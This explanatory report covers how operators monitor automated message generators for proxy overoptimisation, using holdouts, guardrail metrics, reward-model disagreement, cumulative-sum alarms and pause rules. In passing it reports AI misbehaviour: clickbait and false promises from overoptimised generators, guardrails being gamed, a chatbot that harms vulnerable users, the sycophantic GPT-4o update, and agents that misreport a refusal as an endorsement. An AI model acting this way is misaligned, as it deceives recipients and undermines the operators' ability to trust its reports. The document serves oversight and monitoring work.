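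Combining metrics can improve on any single one. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* describes a weighted combination that Google tried on more than 500 later experiments. It produced significant results 8.5 times as often as the short-term version of the outcome, daily active users. When the long-term effect was significant, the combination detected it 72% of the time, compared with about 41% for short-term daily active users. It never gave a significant result in the opposite direction to the long-term effect, though this happened in under 1% of experiments in Google's other analyses.

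When a test measures both the proxy and the outcome, the operator can use both. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes deciding by

a × effect on the proxy + (1 − a) × effect on the outcome

where the weight a falls as the test grows and rises with the quality of the proxy. Operators with a good proxy should run more, smaller tests, while those with a poor one should run fewer, larger tests.

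A proxy can work on average but fail for some groups. *PROXIMA* (2026) describes how to score an existing proxy and find those groups, which matters if a system can learn to mislead a small minority. Another check is to make the product slightly worse on purpose, as Bing did, and see which metrics go up.

These methods test a proxy only against the outcome the operator chooses, which at Google was daily active users. To test a proxy against value to recipients, the operator would have to survey a random sample of them in each experiment and use their answers as the outcome.

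### When a generator leaves the tested range

The biggest limitation of all these tests is that past texts may be a poor guide to what a new generator writes. Both Google papers assume that true effects in future experiments will follow the same distribution as in past ones. That is reasonable for small adjustments to a recommendation system, but much less so for a generator that searches thousands of drafts for the ones most likely to get clicks. Under that much selection, the relationship between the metric and value that held for ordinary texts can break down, which is known as extremal Goodhart.

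Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe thought an index worked well only for experiments like the ones it was learned from. For example, an index learned from notification tests could badly mislead a company changing its ranking algorithm. They also thought short-run and long-run effects more often point in opposite directions when a change affects content quality, as a headline generator does.

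Past records also contain too few failures, because companies usually stop obviously bad tests early and so seldom learn the long-run effects of very harmful changes. A proxy with an excellent record on good changes may therefore have been tested on few bad ones.

Even a change in the strength of a relationship can make an old index unreliable. In one of Chen's simulations, the effect of the proxy on the outcome rose from 0.5 to 0.7 after the index was fitted. The index's 95% confidence intervals then contained the true effect only 31% of the time.

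In the invented record, the human-written texts changed the click rate by between −0.6 and +0.7 points. The gains of 1.2 and 1.6 points were outside that tested range, which would have been a warning sign before anyone knew about renewals. A gain inside the range can still be misleading, because a generator could raise the click rate by 0.4 points with a false promise that no human writer had tried.

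An operator needs to run some long tests on the generator's own texts. Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that even a few long experiments can show whether an index works, though building an index from experiments alone takes at least as many experiments as the index has components. The tests should include the drafts that the reward model scores highest, because the system will send those. If the operator later moves from choosing among five drafts to choosing among a thousand, it should test again, because the winning texts may be of a different kind.

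## Monitoring a running system for drift

A test before launch covers only the texts the generator was producing at the time. Later updates to the system, or changes in its recipients or in spam filters, can alter how well clicks track value. An operator whose system sends messages without human review therefore has to keep checking whether they still do. The fastest checks use only the text, while the outcomes that matter most can take months to appear.

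### A long-run holdout

A holdout group for a messaging system can receive no automated messages or an older version of them. A group that receives none shows whether the system is worth running at all, but only through outcomes such as purchases and visits, because people can't click on or unsubscribe from emails they don't get. If the group receives an older version, the operator can compare every metric but won't learn whether both versions do harm.

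The operator can isolate the effect of the writing by sending the holdout group plain templates about the same items at the same times. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (Agrawal, 2026) describes such a test at the delivery company DoorDash, where changing only the wording raised engagement by 1.8%. Agrawal warns that companies often credit generated text with gains that came from better targeting or timing.

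Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* gives the typical size of a holdout as 1–5% of users. It reports cases at Spotify where changes that each did well in their own tests added up to a loss over several months. Datadog, which like Spotify sells testing software, describes a second small group that takes part in no tests and receives only the winning versions. Comparing the holdout with this group is cleaner than comparing it with all other users, because some of them are always receiving a version that will lose its test.

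*Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) describes a large holdout. Software agents from aampe, the researchers' employer, chose the content, timing and channel of messages to 8.8 million inactive customers of a delivery app. A random 10% of these customers kept getting the app's usual messages. Marketers managed the content for the first four months, and the agents then worked from a fixed library of human-written components for seven more.

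| Change compared with the holdout | Managed phase | Unattended phase |
|---|---|---|
| Days with an app opening from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Days with any engagement | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Days with a conversion, such as an order | +0.3% | +0.2% |

An operator that watched only notification clicks would have considered the agents a huge success throughout. In the unattended phase, the margin of error for conversions was 0.27 points, so even a holdout of about 880,000 people was too small to show whether the agents were still bringing in extra orders. All the gains were shrinking by the end. Jeunen and colleagues don't report how many people turned notifications off, so it is unknown whether the extra clicks came with more opt-outs.

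The comparison should cover everyone originally assigned to each group, including people who have left. According to *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026), averages over active users can miss a change's total effect. Suppose 1,000 people average 5 clicks a month, and a new version drives away the 200 least interested, who each clicked once a month. The average among those who remain rises to 6, although total monthly clicks fall from 5,000 to 4,800.

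Holdouts also become less reliable over time. Agrawal reports that notifications written from templates typically lose 15–25% of their click-through rate over 30 days as people get used to them. If the holdout keeps receiving the same templates, the system's lead over it may grow even if the system hasn't improved. A holdout also measures the combined effect of every version since it began, a difficulty that Sigerson and colleagues describe for long experiments. Starting a fresh holdout every few months gives a better estimate for recent versions, but the operator also needs to keep part of the old one to see slow effects.

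### Guardrails, and why harm shows up late

Guardrail metrics can reveal harm sooner than renewals can, and each misses a different group of unhappy people.

| Guardrail | What a rise suggests | When it arrives | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits after a click | The page didn't match the headline or subject line | Seconds | Readers who can't tell that a claim is false |
| Hidden posts or notifications | People don't want this kind of item | Minutes to days | People who scroll past |
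| Spam complaints | Strong annoyance | Hours to days | People who delete the email, or never see it because it went to spam |
| Unsubscribes | People no longer want any messages | Hours to weeks | People who set up a filter or don't trust the link |
| Refunds | The product didn't match the promise | Weeks | Customers who don't bother to return it |

Many of these reactions arrive quickly, but they are rare, so the operator has to wait for enough of them. The table uses the same rule of thumb as the earlier estimates for clicks and sales: n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d² people per group. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) describes this rule as widely adopted in academia and industry. The last column assumes that each group gains 10,000 new people a week.

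| Change to detect | People per group | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Click-through rate from 3.0% to 3.3% | 52,000 | 5 |
| Unsubscribes from 0.20% to 0.25% | 128,000 | 13 |
| Unsubscribes from 0.20% to 0.22% | 800,000 | 80 |

The operator can confirm the gain in clicks after five weeks but needs thirteen to have a good chance of noticing that unsubscribes have risen by a quarter. For the eight weeks in between, the new version looks like a success with no known harm. If unsubscribes rise by only a tenth, the same relative change as in clicks, the operator will probably have gone through several more versions before there is enough data to detect the rise. It is therefore safer to limit a new version to part of the audience until there is enough data on the guardrail metrics, even when the click result is already clear.

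A small holdout makes the operator wait longer for a result. Detecting the rise from 0.20% to 0.25% with a 5% holdout requires about 67,000 people in the holdout and 1.3 million in total.

Small publishers may never reach these numbers. *Monte Carlo Power Analysis for Small-System A/B Trials* (2026) uses simulations to estimate that a newsletter experiment needs 300–400 users per group to detect an increase in engagement with an odds ratio of 1.5, such as a rise from 20% to 27%. In a group of 400, an unsubscribe rate of 0.2% is less than one person. A publisher of that size will learn more about harm by reading its own messages and asking subscribers what they think.

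A guardrail result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that a change is safe. *TIM* (2024) describes a system for timing a video app's notifications, which raised daily active users by 0.1%. The share of people switching notifications off rose by 0.448%, with a p-value of 0.47, and the paper calls this neutral. Those figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.8% to a rise of about 1.7%. Calling the result neutral is fair only if the company could accept a rise of about 1.7%, given that people who switch notifications off may never turn them back on.

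An operator can avoid this ambiguity by deciding beforehand how much harm to tolerate. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends testing each guardrail twice, once for whether the harm is below the tolerated margin and once for whether there is any harm. Suppose the margin for unsubscribes is 0.05 percentage points and the measured rise is 0.02, with a confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.03. The version passes the first test, but the second shows that it increases unsubscribes. The operator can then reconsider whether the margin was too generous.

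### Checks on the text

Before each message goes out, a program can compare its factual statements with their source, such as the article behind a headline. The program also needs to check every price, deadline and claim of scarcity against current records, because an offer that was true last week may have expired. Agrawal's example of a false claim of scarcity is "Only 1 left!" when there is plenty in stock.

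*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of this kind at Amazon, in which people reviewed 150,000 generated headlines and descriptions for search advertisements and rejected 2.79%. About half of the rejected texts were irrelevant to the search, and 14% contained exaggerated claims. An earlier version of the system wrote about ice hockey for people who searched for "Stanley Cup", when the popular product by that name was a water bottle.

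An automated judge that combined a language model with fixed rules agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of the texts, but a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them on 97.21%. Texts that the judge approved and the reviewers rejected made up 1.53% of the total, so the judge missed about 55% of the texts that the reviewers had rejected. At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the judge still missed about 35% of them, and it also rejected acceptable texts amounting to 35% of all the texts.

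The human reviewers were also unreliable. When Amazon rechecked a sample of their decisions, it found mistakes in 3% of acceptances and 29% of rejections. If those rates hold for all 150,000 texts, nearly 5% were unacceptable, and the reviewers caught only about 40% of the unacceptable ones.

Drift is easier to detect when several people rate the same texts. Nie and colleagues found that training one of Meta's reward models raised its agreement with individual raters by only about one percentage point, but by about four points on examples where three raters had agreed with one another. Disagreement between raters had hidden most of the improvement, and it could hide a decline in the same way.

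The sample also has to be large enough to catch rare faults, and at least part of it should be random. Liu and colleagues describe choosing 1,000 keywords for human review from 20 million a day. A random sample of that size has a 37% chance of missing a fault that affects one keyword in 1,000. Amazon also tried picking the cases where the judge was least certain. This finds the judge's weaknesses efficiently, but the share of bad texts in such a sample is a poor estimate of the overall share.

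Amazon updates its judge because standards and products change. An update can make the rejection rate jump even if the writing stays the same. To tell whether a jump came from the judge or the writing, an operator can keep a fixed set of texts and score it with both the old judge and the new one.

Operators can get an even earlier warning of overoptimisation by counting stylistic habits. Meta tracks length, emojis and stock phrases, and compares the replies that raters prefer with those they reject. In one audit, "OMG" appeared in 4.14% of replies and "mind blown" in 3.2%. Such habits are common enough to measure quickly. By the same sample-size rule, detecting a rise from 4% to 5% takes about 6,100 replies per version, which a large system produces in minutes. A sudden jump gives the operator a reason to read some replies, since the count doesn't show whether users mind the phrase.

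None of these checks can catch a message that is accurate, well written and unwanted.

### Disagreement between reward models

An operator can also score each new version with a second reward model that wasn't used to choose or train it. If the first model's scores keep rising while the second's stay flat or fall, the system has probably learned the first model's quirks. This check takes minutes and doesn't require sending anything to recipients. At Meta, version 12, which failed, had different win rates on user and internal traffic, and the gap was visible before the seven-day user test ended.

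The check works only if the two models make different mistakes. Meta uses one reward model that scores replies separately and another that compares them in pairs, but it trains both on the same kind of preference data. Two models trained on clicks will probably both favour the same clickbait. Training the second on survey answers, complaints or refunds would be more informative, though the operator may have little such data. Both models also need to be compared regularly with new human judgements, since they can become outdated together.

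### Breakdowns by group

Averages can hide serious harm to a few people, as in the simulated chatbot that gave harmful advice only to the vulnerable 2% of its users. Suppose a sales system misleads 2% of its recipients, and their complaint rate rises from 0.2% to 1% while everyone else's stays at 0.2%. The overall rate rises only to 0.216%, and the operator would need about 1.25 million people per version to detect the change. Measuring the affected group separately would take about 1,500 of its members per version, out of about 75,000 recipients.

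It is hard to know which group to look at. Age, language and length of membership are obvious choices, but a system can target susceptible people by a combination of traits that nobody thought to check. The operator can instead group recipients by how the system treats them, for example by how many follow-ups they get or how far their messages depart from the standard text. The operator should look most closely at the people whose treatment is most unusual.

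Looking at many groups also produces false alarms. With 20 independent groups and the usual 5% test, at least one will show a significant difference 64% of the time even when nothing is wrong. A stricter threshold of 0.25% for each group brings this down to about 5% but makes real harm harder to detect. When the possible harm is severe, it is better to keep the looser threshold and check any significant result against new data.

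A proxy can also be worth different amounts in different groups. In a simulation by Chen, 30% of people are heavy users, for whom each extra unit of the proxy adds 0.8 to the outcome. For the rest, who are casual users, the gain can be as low as zero. In that case, if the proxy rises equally for everyone, each unit adds 0.24 on average. The average falls if casual users account for more than 70% of the rise.

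### An alarm for the link between clicks and purchases

An operator can check whether clicks still lead to purchases by repeating a small experiment every week. The operator sends the current version to one random group and an older version to another, then calculates how many extra purchases came with each 100 extra clicks. This is a better guide than raw purchases per click because both groups experience the same holidays and price changes.

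Weekly estimates are noisy. Suppose 25,000 people receive each version, about 0.2% of them buy, and the current version raises the click rate by 2 percentage points. If the normal result is 5 extra purchases per 100 extra clicks, chance alone gives the weekly estimate a standard deviation of about 2. A single result of 2 or 3 is therefore weak evidence of drift, but several in a row suggest a real decline.

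A cumulative-sum alarm adds up such shortfalls. For each week, the operator calculates

y = (this week's estimate − normal value) ÷ standard deviation

C = max(0, last week's C − y − k)

and raises the alarm when C exceeds a limit h. The allowance k stops ordinary small shortfalls from accumulating. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* sets k at half the shift that one wants to detect, in standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an invented campaign might look like this:

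| Week | Extra purchases per 100 extra clicks | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 4.6 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 2.6 | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 4.0 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.8 | −1.6 | 2.2 |
| 9 | 2.2 | −1.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 | −0.8 | 3.4 |
| 11 | 1.2 | −1.9 | 4.8 |
| 12 | 1.6 | −1.7 | 6.0 (alarm) |

No single week is two standard deviations below normal, but by week 12 the evidence of a decline is strong. C has been above zero for eight weeks. The average over those weeks is 2.5, so an extra click now appears to bring half as many purchases as it used to, though the click rate itself may not have changed.

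With these settings, a chart that tracks both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once every 465 weeks on average. It takes an average of 10.4 weeks to detect a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 44 weeks for a chart that flags only single results more than three standard deviations from normal. A shift of half a standard deviation takes an average of 38 weeks to detect. Testing more people each week reduces the noise, which makes detection faster.

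The operator can't tell from the alarm why the link has weakened. The text may have become more misleading, or the product may have become less attractive to the people who click. The ratio also becomes useless if the two versions get nearly the same number of clicks, because its denominator is then close to zero.

### Pausing and restarting

Since monitoring takes time to detect a fault, the operator also needs to limit how much harm the system can do before then. If the system sends 5,000 messages a day and a check takes three days to detect a fault, up to 15,000 faulty messages can go out. A daily sending limit caps this number, and a limit for each recipient stops the system from raising its reply count through endless follow-ups.

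Limits on each update, such as Meta's ceiling on reward-model win rates, serve a similar purpose. Because many small changes can add up, the operator should also compare every new version with a fixed reference, such as the version from six months earlier.

The rules for stopping should exist before anyone has good results to defend. An operator might adopt rules like these, with thresholds that suit its own risks:

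| Signal | Automatic response | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| A stylistic count doubles, or two reward models diverge | Block the new version and keep the current one | Several people read a random sample |
| A guardrail exceeds its margin | Return to the last approved version | Someone finds the cause, and a small test stays within the margin |
| The cumulative-sum alarm sounds | Stop optimising for clicks | A new experiment shows that clicks predict purchases again |
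| A sent message contains a false promise | Stop sending | Someone corrects the error with recipients and fixes its source |

The mildest signals lead to responses that are easy to reverse, so the operator can tolerate some false alarms. But returning to an old version isn't always safe, because recipients and filters may have changed since it last ran.

The operator should also practise rolling back changes. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it first edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took around 24 hours. An operator that sends email can't withdraw messages once they are delivered, so it has more reason to test changes on a small audience first.

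A named person should approve each restart, ideally someone whose pay doesn't depend on clicks or replies. The system should have no access to the controls. The operator can make the cumulative-sum alarm more sensitive for a while after a restart by starting C at half the limit. In the textbook's calculations, this cuts the average time to detect a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 observations to 6.35, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 observations to 430.

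Some operators also have a legal duty to look for harm. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks from their algorithms, and to undergo independent audits. The act doesn't require a holdout or any particular guardrail, and this duty doesn't apply to companies that only send sales emails.

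### How monitoring fails

Guardrails can become targets. If an operator penalises its system when readers leave within ten seconds, the system may learn to put the fact they came for at the bottom of the page, which reduces early exits but wastes more of readers' time. Leaving a guardrail out of the reward reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because people who keep choosing versions with good guardrail results will gradually favour versions whose problems the guardrail happens to miss. An operator can keep one measure, such as an occasional survey, out of both the reward and routine launch decisions.

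Delayed outcomes can cause false alarms as well as late ones. People who received an email last week have had less time to buy than those who received one in March, so the newest messages seem less effective. The operator should compare messages at the same age, for example by counting purchases within 14 days of sending. In the invented campaign, this would delay the alarm from week 12 to week 14.

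Delays also make it hard to tell which update caused the harm. Participants in a workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues reported that a change in social media ranking takes around a month to have half its long-term effect on daily use. If a system changes every week, a fall in use today may come from an update that was replaced a month ago, in which case reversing only the latest update would not help.

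Holdouts can be contaminated when the system and the comparison version learn from the same data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) cites an experiment in which a platform recommended more recent posts to some users. The control group also began to see and read more of these posts, because its algorithm learned from the first group's clicks.

Sharing data can even make the worse algorithm look better. Suppose one algorithm always sends the subject line with the best record so far, while another keeps trying alternatives. On its own, the first can keep sending a poor line. In a shared test, it learns from the other's trials without sending weak lines itself, so it gets more clicks. Li, Wang and Wang suggest gradually moving more users to the apparent winner. If overall performance then gets worse, that algorithm is probably the worse one.

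A shared domain reputation can also hurt email holdouts. If the automated messages attract complaints and Gmail starts sending everything from the company's domain to spam, the holdout's messages will also go unread. Both groups will then do badly, but the difference between them may stay the same. To notice this, the operator has to track each group's absolute results as well as the difference, and ideally send the holdout's messages from a separate domain.

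Finally, an agent that reports its own results can make all the other checks useless. In AI Village, agents reported a charity's refusal as an endorsement, an error an agent can make without intending to deceive the operator. Figures on complaints, refunds and purchases should come directly from mail provider and payment system records that the agent can't edit. The agent can still write a summary, but someone should regularly compare it with those records and with the replies.
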